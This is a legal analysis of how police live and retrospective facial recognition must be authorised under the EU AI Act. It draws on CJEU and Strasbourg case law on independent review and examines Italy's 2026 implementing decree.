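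## How independent and how thorough the authorising body must be

A record of 40 approvals for 40 requests means little without knowing who approved them and what that person had read. Article 5(3) requires approval by a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding, but it does not define independence or specify how closely the authority must examine a request. The CJEU and the European Court of Human Rights have set standards for both in cases about phone records, internet data and wiretaps. The CJEU does not appear to have ruled on Article 5(3) yet.

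The CJEU's cases interpret a 2002 directive on privacy in electronic communications, which covers surveillance only where the state makes telecoms or internet companies process data for it. Police who use their own cameras fall outside that directive. But the CJEU derived its standards from the principle of proportionality and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also binds a state that authorises searches under Article 5. Article 5(3) also closely resembles the CJEU's established formula, which requires prior review by a court or an independent administrative body, on a reasoned request, with an exception for duly justified urgency. The European Convention on Human Rights binds every Member State directly, and Charter rights that correspond to Convention rights offer at least the same protection.

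### Prosecutors and police officers

The leading case on independence is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 2 March 2021* (2021), usually cited as *Prokuratuur*, the Estonian word for the public prosecutor's office. An Estonian court had sentenced a woman, H. K., to two years in prison for a series of thefts, the use of another person's bank card, and violence against people involved in court proceedings. Part of the evidence came from her phone records, which the district prosecutor's office had authorised investigators to obtain, in one instance for nearly a year.

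By law, Estonian prosecutors act independently and must look for evidence in a suspect's favour as well as against them. The CJEU held that this was not enough to let them authorise access to data. The reviewer must be a third party to the authority requesting the data, must not be involved in the investigation, and must be neutral towards the parties to the criminal case. A prosecutor who directs the investigation and later brings the charges is responsible for presenting the case to a court, not ruling on it. Estonian prosecutors could also request the data themselves.

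In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) applied the same test to the Irish police. The case arose from the murder conviction of a man known as G.D., whom an Irish court had sentenced to life imprisonment, according to the Court of Justice's press release, *The Court confirms that EU law precludes the general and indiscriminate retention* (2022). A 2011 Irish law let police officers ranked chief superintendent or higher approve requests for phone data, with help from a police unit that had some autonomy. People could complain afterwards, and a judge examined how the law was applied.

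The CJEU held that the officer was not a third party, regardless of the unit's autonomy. The later checks did not fix this, because a review after the event cannot prevent access that goes beyond what is strictly necessary. This reasoning almost certainly applies to live identification, where the cameras will have scanned thousands of people before any review. A police force could not make its own legal department the authorising body, even if a judge examined a sample of its decisions every year.

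### Whether a prosecutor is a "judicial authority"

Article 5(3) refers to a "judicial authority", whereas the CJEU's formula refers to a "court". Some legal systems count prosecutors as judicial authorities, and the CJEU has accepted certain prosecutors as judicial authorities that may issue European Arrest Warrants. A government could therefore argue that the AI Act lets prosecutors approve live searches, and this question has already caused a dispute in Italy.

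The argument is weak for a prosecutor who directs the investigation. The CJEU objected to Estonian prosecutors because they were a party to the case, not because they took orders from the government. A prosecutor who wants to find a suspect by face recognition has the same conflict of interest. It would also be odd if the Act required a regulator to be independent but not the prosecutor in charge of the case.

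The argument is stronger when the prosecutor has no part in the case, or when police are looking for a missing person and nobody expects a prosecution. *Prokuratuur* does not settle either situation, because it concerned an office that both directs investigations and brings charges. Some countries have investigating judges, who raise the opposite problem because they are judges but also lead inquiries.

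A regulator can be independent in general and still fail the test in a particular case. Under France's anti-piracy scheme, rights holders' organisations collect the IP addresses of people who illegally share films or music online. The regulator, Arcom (formerly Hadopi), asks internet providers for the names behind those addresses. It sends a warning after the first and second offences and can refer the case to a prosecutor after the third.

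On 30 April 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that this scheme did not comply with EU law. One reason, according to its notice *Protecting copyright from piracy*, was that Arcom could link a person's identity to the pirated works a third time without prior authorisation from a judge or an independent body. La Quadrature du Net, the association that brought the case, concludes in *Hadopi (2009–2026)* that Arcom, although an independent authority, cannot both request data and review the legality of that request.

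For live identification, the case law probably leads to these results.

| Who approves the search | Does this person or body qualify? |
|---|---|
| Judge with no part in the investigation | Yes |
| Investigating judge who leads the inquiry | Unclear |
| Prosecutor who directs the investigation | Probably not, although the term "judicial authority" leaves room for argument |
| Senior police officer or police legal unit | No |
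| Ministry official who takes instructions from the minister responsible for the police | Very probably not, because the official is open to outside influence |
| Data protection authority | Yes, if it has no part in the search and its decision binds the police |

A data protection authority that approves searches may also supervise police AI and receive the notification of each search. The CJEU's test does not rule this out, because the authority is still a third party in relation to the police. But it would then be supervising the results of its own decisions.

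### If the wrong body approves the search

Police cannot rely on a national law that gives the decision to the wrong body. In the Irish case, the CJEU restated that a national court must refuse to apply national legislation that conflicts with EU law, and that only the CJEU can temporarily suspend this effect. If a state let police superintendents approve live searches, a court following this case law would have to treat the searches as unauthorised.

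The consequences for evidence are less certain. Under *Prokuratuur*, national law generally decides whether a criminal court may use data that police obtained in breach of EU law. But the court must exclude such evidence if the accused cannot comment on it effectively, it comes from a field that judges do not know, and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. By analogy, a court might have to exclude a match from an unauthorised search if the defence cannot find out the threshold or the error rate.

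Article 5 sets no deadline for the judge's decision on an urgent search, but CJEU case law requires the review itself to take place "within a short time" in such cases. Applied to Article 5, this would prevent a judge from leaving a request undecided for weeks while the search continued.

### Whether software can carry out the review

Before ruling on the French anti-piracy scheme, the Conseil d'État asked the CJEU for guidance. In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), the CJEU required, among other conditions, that the prior review "cannot be entirely automated". The French Government had wanted a fully automated review. The regulator sends internet companies several million requests a year, according to the digital rights network EDRi in *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), and the Government argued that the review would be purely objective because it only had to verify that each file contained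 the required information.

In *Affaire C-470/21* (2024, in French), the CJEU reasons that the reviewer must be a natural person because the role requires striking a fair balance between the needs of the investigation and the rights of the people whose data are at stake. The large scale and automation of the processing make a human reviewer more necessary. Software may check some of the information, but only alongside people who meet the standard of independence.

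This reasoning does not depend on internet data, so it should apply fully to face recognition. A program could check that a police request names a listed offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, but it could not decide whether the search is proportionate. However, the ruling excludes only full automation and does not settle how much a judge may rely on a program that recommends approval. The experiments on automation bias suggest that some judges would follow the recommendation too readily.

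The same judgment narrowed the duty to obtain prior review. The CJEU held that police or regulators need it only where access to data risks a serious interference with fundamental rights, because the data could allow precise conclusions about a person's private life. Learning the name behind an IP address is not normally that serious. EDRi objects that this gives the police an incentive to describe a search as minor, and that it is often unclear how serious an interference is until somebody independent examines the request.

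The legislators settled this question for searches under Article 5 by requiring authorisation for every use. The question remains open for live searches outside Article 5, such as searches for vulnerable missing adults, which some countries treat as an administrative matter. Even there, police would struggle to argue that a search is harmless because it is short. In *Prokuratuur*, the CJEU held that the reviewer must judge seriousness by the risk that a type of data generally poses, since nobody can know what the data will reveal before seeing them. A record of who entered a station, clinic or union office, and when, can reveal as much about someone's habits as phone location data.

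### The power and the duty to refuse

A reviewer must also be able to refuse a request. On the same day as the piracy judgment, the CJEU decided a case from Bolzano, Italy, in which a prosecutor wanted phone records to identify who had stolen two mobile phones (Agence Europe, *Judges must be entitled to refuse or restrict access to telephone records*). Italian law listed aggravated theft among the offences that justify such access, but the CJEU held that the national court must still be entitled to refuse or restrict it, according to the press release reproduced in IEU Monitoring's *Privacy and prosecution of serious offences* (2024).

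The Bolzano ruling supports the view that a judge may refuse a live search for a small-scale drug dealer even though the offence qualifies under Article 5. A national law that required judges to approve every request that met the formal criteria would be hard to defend.

In the piracy case, the CJEU went further and required the reviewer to refuse access if the suspected offence is minor and access would allow precise conclusions about the suspect's private life. The equivalent for live identification is refusing a request that lacks a permitted objective or evidence that the search is strictly necessary.

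### Approvals on a template

In *HYA and Others* (2023), the CJEU had to decide whether a judge may approve surveillance by signing a standard text. Between 10 April and 15 May 2017, Bulgarian prosecutors filed seven applications to tap the phones of four people suspected of serious offences. They later accused the four and a fifth person of smuggling migrants across Bulgaria's borders in an organised group. Each application described in detail the evidence, the suspect's alleged role and why other methods would not work.

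The president of the specialised criminal court granted every application on the day it arrived, using a template designed to fit all possible cases. Each authorisation stated only its period of validity and that the legal requirements had been met, without naming the suspect, the phone number, the offence or the evidence.

The CJEU accepted this practice on conditions. It reasoned that a judge who examines a detailed application and then signs the template endorses the application's reasons, and that repeating them would be artificial. But the person under surveillance, once informed, and any court that later reviews the authorisation must be able to read both documents and understand "easily and unambiguously" from the two together why the judge approved the request. Otherwise, the state has breached the duty to give reasons.

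This solution tests only the file, and a judge who reads seven good applications and agrees with them produces the same papers as one who signs all seven unread. Schröder notes in *Pre-drafted template text as statement of reasons* that without a statement of reasons, decisions may be arbitrary or neglect relevant factors. Writing even three sentences about a particular suspect forces a judge to open the application, whereas signing a template does not.

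The Strasbourg court has been somewhat stricter. It regards a statement of reasons, however short, as an essential safeguard against abuse, because only reasons can confirm that the judge properly examined the application. In *Dragojević v. Croatia* (2015), an investigating judge authorised secret surveillance in a drug trafficking investigation without giving adequate reasons, and the Croatian courts accepted a justification supplied later. The Strasbourg court found a breach of the right to private life.

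In *HYA*, the CJEU distinguished *Dragojević* as a case about whether courts could supply missing reasons afterwards, not whether the reasons were already apparent from the application. The distinction is defensible, and the two rulings are compatible if the application was complete from the start. If it was incomplete, a template approval fails under both.

The CJEU also relied on *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria*, in which the Strasbourg court accepted that a lack of individual reasons does not automatically prove that a judge failed to review the request. In the same January 2022 judgment, however, the Strasbourg court found that Bulgaria's surveillance laws breached the Convention. *Bulgaria's surveillance laws violate rights, court rules* (Staudenmaier, 2022) reports that a parliamentary inquiry found the authorities had eavesdropped on more than 900 citizens, including journalists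 and activists. Bulgaria's record was therefore a weak basis for presuming that judges read the authorisations they signed.

*HYA* may not carry over to live identification. Recital 35 of the AI Act calls for an "express and specific" authorisation, and a text that names no person or place is hardly specific. *HYA* also relies on the target's right to read the application afterwards. A phone tap mainly affects the target, and to a lesser extent the people they call, but cameras in a station might scan 40,000 people who are not targets. If officers stopped an innocent man because of a false match, he would need to read the application as much as the target would. *HYA* does not clearly give him that right, since the application concerns someone else. A short decision stating the place, period, people sought and main reasons would avoid most of these problems.

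### What the judge must be able to verify

In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the Strasbourg court dealt with judges who lacked the relevant information. Zakharov, a publisher who chaired a media freedom organisation, complained that mobile operators had to install equipment that let the Russian security service intercept all calls without prior judicial authorisation (EU Law Analysis, 2015).

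Russian law required the agency to submit a reasoned request and the judge to give reasons, and it let the judge demand supporting material. But Zakharov pointed out that the law also prohibited the agency from showing judges material about undercover agents, informers, or the organisation and tactics of an operation. The Strasbourg court agreed that judges who do not see such material cannot assess whether there are enough facts to support the suspicion.

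Practice fell short of the law. The European Court of Human Rights recorded three Russian courts' accounts of how they handled interception requests. One never received supporting material, another received it for some requests, and the third received it for all. No judge at any of the three ever asked for more, such as proof that a phone number belonged to the suspect. Two of the courts had authorised interception of unidentified people's communications.

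The Strasbourg court found a violation of the right to private life. It held that an authorising body must be able to verify that there is a reasonable suspicion, based on facts, against the person concerned. It also noted that Russian law did not require judges to verify that suspicion or to apply tests of necessity and proportionality, although Russia's Constitutional Court had told them to check that interception was justified. In *Dudchenko v. Russia* (2017), it found another violation because the judges who approved the surveillance had not made these checks.

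These requirements fit live identification well, since Article 5 already requires objective evidence or clear indications. For an abducted girl, "reasonable suspicion" has to be replaced, for example by facts showing that she is a victim and is likely to pass the cameras. The duty to disclose should also apply. If the police withheld the match threshold as a tactical secret, or the manufacturer refused to disclose test results, the judge would be in much the same position as the Russian judges.

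### Scanning a crowd to find one person

*Zakharov* is harder to apply to travellers who are not on the watch list. According to Just Security, the Strasbourg court required an authorisation to identify either a specific person or a single set of premises. A live search of one station for two named people appears to meet that requirement. But a wiretap on one suspect's phone records the suspect and the people they talk to, while the cameras process the face of every traveller, whether or not they are suspected of anything.

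The Irish case gives governments some support for scanning everyone at a station. There the CJEU allowed states to make companies retain communications data for everyone in places such as stations and airports, without specific indications of a planned crime, if objective factors show a high risk of serious offences. But this permission covered only storage. Police still needed prior review to see the data, and could normally see only suspects' data. A live system collects and compares every face at once, so the authorisation has to cover both steps. Article 5 also requires a specifically targeted individual, so a high local crime rate is not enough.

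EDRi argues in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) that live face recognition in public places can never be strictly necessary and proportionate, and suggests challenging authorisations in court on that ground. If EDRi is right, even the most independent and careful judge could not lawfully approve a search. The legislators evidently disagreed, since Article 5 permits such searches, but the Charter ranks above the AI Act, so a court could still find them unlawful. A court is more likely, though, to strike down a search that is too broad than to reject all of them.

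### The minimum for a lawful review

A review of a live identification request should include at least the following elements, some of which have firmer support in the case law than others.

| Element | How firmly it applies to live identification |
|---|---|
| A reviewer outside the police and the investigation, whose decision is binding | Firmly, except for the dispute over prosecutors |
| A decision before the search or, in genuine urgency, soon after it starts | Firmly |
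| A human who weighs the interests on both sides | Firmly |
| Access to the facts behind the request, and the power to ask for more | Firmly |
| A check of the grounds, necessity and proportionality, including the place, period and people sought | Firmly, since Article 5 also requires it |
| The power to refuse or narrow the search | Firmly |
| Reasons that the target and a later court can understand | Firmly, though courts may disagree on how much the decision itself must contain |
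| Consideration of the system's error rates | By inference from Article 5 and the case law |

None of the judgments expressly requires the authorising body to examine how reliable a technical system is. This mattered less for phone data, because a wiretap records the right line as long as the number is right. The closest parallel in *Zakharov* is that no proof was requested that a number belonged to the suspect. With face recognition, that link is uncertain for each match, and the judge has to consider the uncertainty in advance.

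The CJEU addressed reliability most directly in the piracy judgment, where it observed that automated processing is likely to produce some false positives and that third parties might misuse large amounts of personal data. It therefore required an independent body to check the system at regular intervals, including its effectiveness and reliability. Police could argue that reliability is therefore a matter for this separate inspection, not for the judge who approves a particular search.

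That argument would be stronger if such inspections existed. Article 5 does not require them, so a state that allows live identification would have to provide for them in its own law. The CJEU's reasoning gives it good grounds to do so. Even a recent inspection would not cover the threshold, crowd or watch list of the particular search.

*HYA* strengthens the argument that Article 5(3) indirectly requires police to disclose error rates. A later court must be able to see from the application and the decision why the judge found the legal conditions satisfied. If neither document contains an error rate or other evidence of accuracy, that court cannot see why the judge considered the risk of stopping innocent people acceptable. The better view is therefore that the judge must assess the system's reliability, although a court could decide otherwise.

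The judge does not have to test the software or appoint an expert. In the case of the abducted girl, it would probably be enough if the police's one-page summary also stated who had measured the false match rate and under what conditions, and if the judge weighed that rate against the urgency of finding her. If an application only describes the system as highly accurate, the judge should ask for the false match rate.

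## National laws: Italy's 2026 decree and other Member States

Italy's Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, in force since 30 September, lets a public prosecutor authorise a live biometric identification search meant to prevent a threat, but requires a judge to authorise one that is part of a criminal investigation. Article 5 of the AI Act requires a national law of this kind before police may use live identification.

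Parliament had delegated the drafting of the decree to the Government in a 2025 law on AI, so parliamentary committees could only give an opinion on the text. The Cabinet approved a first draft on 10 June 2026 and sent it to Parliament on 24 June. The Cabinet gave final approval on 4 August, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), and the official gazette published the decree on 15 September.

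### Two routes to a live search

The draft (Camera dei Deputati, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026) set out both procedures in detail. Article 8 covered prevention and searches for missing people and certain victims, and a new Article 359-ter of the Code of Criminal Procedure covered investigations.

| Draft of June 2026 | Prevention and missing people (Article 8) | Criminal investigation (Article 359-ter) |
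|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Provincial police chief, provincial commander of the Carabinieri or the financial police, or head of certain central police services | Public prosecutor |
| Who authorises | Chief prosecutor in the district capital | Judge for preliminary investigations |
| Longest period | 15 days, renewable | 15 days, renewable |
| Who can start an urgent search | The same police chiefs and commanders, after telling the prosecutor, if only orally | The prosecutor, or police officers if they cannot wait for the prosecutor |
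| Deadline for requesting approval | 24 hours after the start | 24 hours |
| Deadline for the decision | A further 24 hours | A further 48 hours |

The final decree keeps this division of powers, according to Mondaq's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), a law firm's summary of the published text. The prosecutor authorises preventive use for up to 15 days, with extensions for stated reasons. The judge for preliminary investigations, who rules on requests during an inquiry but does not lead it, authorises investigative use at the prosecutor's request.

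Article 359-ter covers suspects in serious crimes, fugitives and specific victims. The draft limited the crimes to those that qualify under Article 5. It required an existing detention order or an enforceable sentence for fugitives.

The two routes overlapped. In the hypothetical case of the girl abducted outside her school, the draft let a prosecutor ask a judge to authorise a search for her as a crime victim. Article 8, which also covered kidnapping victims, let the police chief ask the prosecutor to authorise the same search. The draft did not specify which route took priority, so the police could have avoided the judge.

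It is less clear whether they could also have put her abductor on the watch list under Article 8. He counts as a suspect under Article 5 of the AI Act, and the draft placed suspects under Article 359-ter. But Article 8 allowed searches for people "identified or identifiable" in relation to the search, and a police lawyer could argue that this includes the man travelling with the girl. A prosecutor who accepted that reading would be approving a search for a suspect without a judge's authorisation.

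### What the order must state and how long it lasts

Under the final Article 8, the prosecutor's authorisation must specify the purpose, the area, the people concerned, the databases and the duration, according to Mondaq. TecnoAndroid's *Riconoscimento facciale AI, la polizia lo usa dal 30 settembre* (2026) reports that a judge's order in an investigation must specify the offence, the purpose, the person sought, the area and the duration. The judge must also give reasons. A court order on a template that names nobody, like those in the Bulgarian wiretapping case, would not meet these requirements.

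TecnoAndroid, a technology news site, reports a one-week limit for investigations, with possible extensions, so the Government seems to have roughly halved the draft's 15-day limit. At the hypothetical station, with two people on the watch list, a week would produce 0.56 false matches on average, compared with 1.2 over 15 evenings. The draft did not limit the number of renewals for either route.

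Neither list includes the match threshold, the length of the watch list or the error rate. Article 9 of the draft, which may be its most useful provision for an authorising body, covered reliability separately. It instructed the Interior Minister, together with the Justice Minister, to issue a decree specifying what police must attach to each request about the system's technical characteristics, accuracy test results and error handling. This rule applied to requests to both prosecutors and judges, and was more specific than anything the AI Act requires.

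How much a judge learns from this depends on what the ministers' decree requires. If it asks only for the manufacturer's overall accuracy figure, the judge would learn little about a particular search. The draft required the ministers to consult the data protection authority and the national AI authorities before issuing the decree, but it set no deadline for doing so. It set a three-month deadline for the separate ministerial decree on recorded footage.

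In Domani's *L'Ai entra nelle indagini* (2026), former magistrate Nello Rossi says the decree confines biometric identification to exceptional cases, but he sees a weakness in the wide room it leaves the Interior Ministry to complete the rules. That ministry is also responsible for the police, so it will help decide what the police must tell the people who check them. Rossi also doubts that people can properly oversee a system whose designers have not built limits into it.

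### Urgent searches

Article 5 of the AI Act sets no deadline for the decision on an urgent search, but the Italian draft did. If police started searching for the abducted girl at 16:40 on Friday under the preventive route, they would need the prosecutor's approval by 16:40 on Sunday at the latest. In an investigation, the judge would have until 16:40 on Monday to decide.

The draft's Article 8 required the police to stop at once and delete the data if they missed a deadline or the prosecutor refused. It also barred any use of results obtained in breach of the rules, a question the AI Act leaves to national law. Article 359-ter contained a similar bar but let investigators keep material that was itself the physical evidence of a crime. The final decree still allows urgent searches on both routes, and the judge must afterwards validate those made in investigations.

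The draft's test for urgency was looser than the impossibility test in Recital 35 of the AI Act. The draft's test was whether delay could cause serious and irreparable harm, which can be true even when a prosecutor is available. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, criticises the rule that lets police begin after an oral notice. The criticism is persuasive because police who can reach a prosecutor by telephone to announce a search can usually ask for permission in the same call.

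### The dispute over prosecutors

The prosecutor's power under Article 8 drew objections during the parliamentary hearings in July. Written evidence to the Camera dei Deputati (2026), the lower house, described it as the article's critical point and noted that the procedure was plainly modelled on preventive wiretaps. A submission to the Camera dei Deputati (2026) a week earlier called on the Government to delete Article 8 or, failing that, to let only prosecutors make requests and only judges grant them, as in investigations. It also objected to letting police compare faces with data from other public administrations.

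The lawyer Micozzi pointed out to the Camera dei Deputati (2026) that the draft created three regimes for biometric identification, with different purposes, conditions and competent authorities. A live search looks the same to a person being scanned under Article 8 and Article 359-ter, and only its official purpose determines whether a judge has examined it.

Il Riformista's *Algoritmi che leggono i volti, banche dati che archiviano* (2026) criticises the weaker safeguard for preventive searches and gives more weight to bystanders who are scanned. It proposes a ban on biometric collection at demonstrations, immediate deletion of faces that do not match, and regular audits by the data protection authority.

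The draft's seven-day limit on keeping biometric data applied to recorded footage from events. For live searches, the draft referred to the ordinary retention periods for police data and did not require the police to delete non-matching faces immediately after a lawful search. The article objects that police could keep biometric data for seven days, which understates the gap for live searches.

In the Government's main defence of the decree, Interior Minister Matteo Piantedosi stressed that the technology would only support officers and that people would always make the final decision after a match, according to L'Eco Vicentino's *Il Governo accelera sul riconoscimento facciale con l'IA* (2026). Terzi, of the governing party Fratelli d'Italia, said the rules respected the AI Act and the constitution. Filippo Sensi, a senator for the opposition Democratic Party, called the text a dangerous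 step and another brick in a coming police state.

Piantedosi's argument does not answer the objection to Article 8, which concerns who decides whether the cameras may search at all. A better defence is that Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, do not take orders from the Government, and already authorise preventive wiretaps. In a preventive search, the police make the request, and the prosecutor may not yet have a case against anyone.

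But the separation can end as soon as the search succeeds. If police find a man planning an attack, the office that approved the search may go on to prosecute him. This is close to the conflict of interest that led the CJEU to reject Estonian prosecutors as reviewers. A judge already handles requests in investigations and could handle preventive ones too, so removing the doubt would have required little change.

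*Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) reports that the decree's final text followed a reprimand from Brussels and a week of arguments between Fratelli d'Italia and its coalition partner Forza Italia. It lists the resulting safeguards as a double check by prosecutor and judge, a ban on permanent biometric archives, a stronger role for the data protection authority and tighter limits on police use. For live identification, the double check applies only in investigations, while a preventive search still needs just the prosecutor's authorisation.

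The ban on archives matters more for preventive searches. Under the approved text, police must create a temporary database for each search, containing only the images needed for that search, and delete it afterwards, according to Fanpage's *Riconoscimento facciale per la Polizia, ok dal cdm alle nuove regole sull'IA*. A prosecutor can therefore check a specific list instead of approving access to a standing collection. Fanpage also reports that police must complete separate impact assessments on fundamental rights and data protection.

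### Secrecy and later supervision

After a live search, the draft required the police to notify the data protection authority of the main details of the authorisation and the result. This goes beyond the Act's minimum and would at least allow the authority to ask why a search failed. The notice would not necessarily include the number of innocent people officers had stopped.

Before sending the notice, police needed clearance from the judicial authority, which could delay it by three months, and by another three if the case required secrecy. For repeated or similar searches, police could send a periodic notice covering several. The approved version also lets prosecutors postpone the notice to protect an investigation, according to Fanpage. The AI Act sets no deadline for the notice, so a six-month delay may be lawful, but it would still prevent the authority receiving it from intervening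 during a 15-day search.

The draft also made preventive searches more secret by applying to them a rule written for preventive wiretaps, Article 226(5) of the code's implementing provisions. Under that rule, investigators may follow up what the police learn, but prosecutors cannot use it as trial evidence and the investigation file cannot mention it. The rule protects defendants from evidence that no judge has approved, but it could also hide a search from the people it harms. If a false match in a preventive search led officers to follow an innocent man, his lawyer might find nothing in the file to explain why.

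The draft's logging rules offer a partial remedy. They required a tamper-proof log of every live search, containing the data listed in Article 12(3) of the AI Act. The police had to keep each log for five years, rather than the Act's minimum of six months. Only the competent authorities could see the logs, for checks on lawfulness, internal control and criminal proceedings, so a wrongly stopped person would depend on one of those authorities to consult them.

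### Human oversight before December 2027

According to Mondaq, Article 3 of Italy's decree also requires a qualified and documented human review before police use a system's results in measures that affect someone's legal position. For high-risk systems, trained staff must provide effective oversight. The decree took effect on 30 September 2026, so this duty could apply fourteen months before Article 14 of the AI Act does.

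The draft required oversight that complied with Article 14, but it also stated twice that its rules created no obligations beyond those in the AI Act. A police force could therefore argue that it need not meet a standard that the EU has postponed. The better answer is that the duty already applies, because the Italian legislators wrote it into a law that is already in application, and a review that began only in December 2027 would leave the provision without effect until then.

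The draft let each police force choose its reviewers through internal procedures and did not specify how many people must check a match. None of its articles on police use lifted the two-person requirement in Article 14(5), so Italian police will need two people to confirm a match once that provision applies, unless another law makes an exception.

The draft's training requirements went further than the weakened Article 4 of the AI Act. Police courses had to ensure that staff, at a minimum, knew the limits, biases and errors of AI systems, especially in biometric recognition, and could interpret results critically. However, the forces had to pay for the courses from existing budgets, and the draft did not require a test of whether officers had acquired this knowledge and skill.

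The decree also adds Article 437-bis to the Criminal Code. The article sets a prison term of one to five years for people who fail to adopt the required safety or oversight measures for high-risk systems, if the failure endangers life or physical safety. The draft applied this to professional users as well, even for gross negligence. In the final version, according to Mondaq, professional users commit an offence only if they intentionally omit human oversight.

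Mondaq does not discuss whether police count as professional users. If they do, the offence might apply to a commander who removed the human check to save on staff, provided someone's safety was at risk. It would be unlikely to apply to an operator who confirmed matches carelessly, and most wrongful stops would not meet the danger requirement.

The rules on compensation may help more often. According to NT+ Diritto, they give injured people access to the system's technical documentation, presume a causal link between the breach and the harm, and let claimants sue near their home. If these rules cover claims against the police, the father and daughter wrongly stopped at the station could use the documentation to show that the system performed poorly on children.

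### Storing the faces of everyone at an event

The Italian decree also regulates recorded footage. The most contested of these rules cover stadiums, concerts and other events with public order risks. Under the draft, cameras at the entrance could extract biometric data from the face of everyone who came in. The system would store the data locally with the names and seat numbers from electronic tickets, and delete everything after seven days. Police could run a biometric comparison only after a crime, to identify a suspect.

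Padella considers this mass surveillance, because the system collects everyone's face before anyone is under suspicion. He argues that postponing the recognition step lets the Government evade the AI Act's ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping from the internet or security cameras. The Government could reply that collecting faces at one gate for seven days is not scraping. This is plausible for one match at one stadium, but weaker if many venues use the system every week, since people are in the database only because they bought a ticket.

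According to Fanpage, the approved version lets cameras record and store faces at such events but prohibits real-time biometric analysis of the crowd and allows analysis only after a crime. If the final text also prevents the system from creating face templates at the gate, much of Padella's objection no longer applies, because ordinary security cameras already record faces.

The final decree requires a judge's approval for targeted searches of these recordings, according to Mondaq. Police do not need approval for the first identification of a potential suspect if they have objective and verifiable evidence connected with the offence. That exception could cover many cases, since police often search footage to find out who committed a crime.

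### Other Member States

Sweden has also opened the option of live identification. The German and Finnish bills on biometric searches cover internet images and recorded material, so neither would give police the legal basis they need for live use.

On 30 September 2026, the day Italy's decree took effect, the fundamental rights agency FRA published a study on legal gaps, secrecy and supervision. Italy has filled the legal gap for live searches by passing a law, but has left secrecy and supervision largely to prosecutors and the Interior Ministry.

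No authority appears to have penalised a police force for breaching the prohibition on live identification, although both the prohibition and the rules on penalties have applied since 2025. Fines may not be available in every country, because Article 99 of the AI Act lets each Member State decide how far its supervisors may fine public authorities. The Commission reprimanded Italy while the decree was still a draft, so the reprimand could lead to changes in the text but was not a penalty for any use of the technology.

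The AI Act does not bind the United Kingdom, where police use live face recognition under their own policies and do not need a judge's approval for each deployment. The High Court upheld this approach in *Thompson and Carlo* (2026), and the Government announced legislation in November 2026. A British court can review whether a police policy is lawful when somebody brings a claim, whereas Article 5 of the Act requires an independent decision on each search.

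## Searching recorded footage under Article 26(10)

EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023), published before the AI Act was adopted, reports that police use biometric identification far more often on recordings than on live video. Article 26(10) of the Act sets weaker rules for searching recordings than Article 5 sets for live identification. Article 26(10) will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the July 2026 amendments, they did not change Article 26(10).

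In a hypothetical case, a man snatches a handbag in a metro station and a security camera records his face. The police do not know who he is.

### When police need an authorisation

Under Article 26(10), police searching for a person suspected or convicted of an offence as part of an investigation must request authorisation beforehand, or "without undue delay and no later than 48 hours". The Act does not specify when the 48 hours begin. In Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), Giannini and Tas count them from the use of the system, which for a week-long search could mean its start or its end. The Commission counts the 24-hour limit for live searches from the first comparison. Counting the 48 hours the same way would stop police from finishing a long search before requesting authorisation.

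Giannini and Tas point out that police do not need an urgent reason to search before getting authorisation. Searching one clip may take minutes, so police could routinely have the result before anyone reviews the request.

A judicial authority can authorise the search, and so can an administrative authority whose decision binds the police and can be reviewed by a court. Article 5 requires the administrative authority to be independent, but Article 26(10) omits that word. Giannini and Tas write that the same authorities decide in both cases, but the wording does not support this. A government could therefore try to give the task to an office in its interior ministry. Judicial review is a poor substitute for independence, because somebody has to bring a case. Police can challenge a refusal, but the person they are looking for usually does not know that a search was approved.

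Article 26(10) does not say that an administrative authority approving a search must be independent, but the CJEU's rulings on phone records may require it, at least when police search months of footage for one person. The argument is weaker when police compare a single picture with a database.

Article 26(10) also gives the authorising body little to examine. It limits each use to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, but it does not repeat Article 5's requirements to show objective evidence or clear indications and to weigh the harm of using the system against the harm of not using it. An official might satisfy the procedure by approving a form that contains only a name and an offence, which is too little information to judge the request.

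### Searches that need no authorisation

Police do not need an authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on "objective and verifiable facts directly ...". For example, a station's recording may show a man taking a handbag, so they may compare his face with their photographs. Once they know his name and want to trace his movements through the station's recordings, they need an authorisation.

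The requirement also does not seem to cover people who are neither suspects nor convicts. Police need a judge's approval to look for the abducted girl by live identification, but the Act does not require approval to search the previous day's recordings for her. They would need an authorisation to search those recordings for her abductor, because a witness has already identified him.

Article 26(10) does not depend on a national law in the way Article 5 does, so EDRi's 2024 guide goes too far in arguing that police may not use retrospective identification at all until their state has updated its laws to meet the Act's conditions. Police do still need a legal basis under data protection law. Giannini and Tas cite the European Data Protection Board's view that a state cannot provide one merely by copying the Law Enforcement Directive's general clause on sensitive data. This objection can be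 raised now, before Article 26(10) applies.

| | Real-time identification (Article 5) | Retrospective identification (Article 26(10)) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Finding certain victims and missing people, preventing specified threats, finding suspects of serious listed offences | Any purpose with a link to a criminal offence or proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence, or a specific missing person |
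| Authorising body | Judicial authority or independent administrative authority | Judicial authority or administrative authority, subject to judicial review |
| Deadline for the request | Before use, or within 24 hours if urgent | Before use or within 48 hours, even if not urgent |
| Searches without authorisation | None | Initial identification of a potential suspect, and apparently searches for people who are not suspects or convicts |
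| Consequence of refusal | Police stop at once and immediately delete all data, results and outputs | Police stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the use |
| Reporting | Police notify two authorities of each use, and the Commission publishes yearly figures | Police document each use, show the file to the two authorities on request, and report to them yearly |
| Date of application | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027, or up to 2 August 2030 for older systems |

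Refusing authorisation has less effect once a retrospective search has finished. Police must delete the data, but investigators may remember a name the search produced, and Article 26(10) does not prohibit them from following it up.

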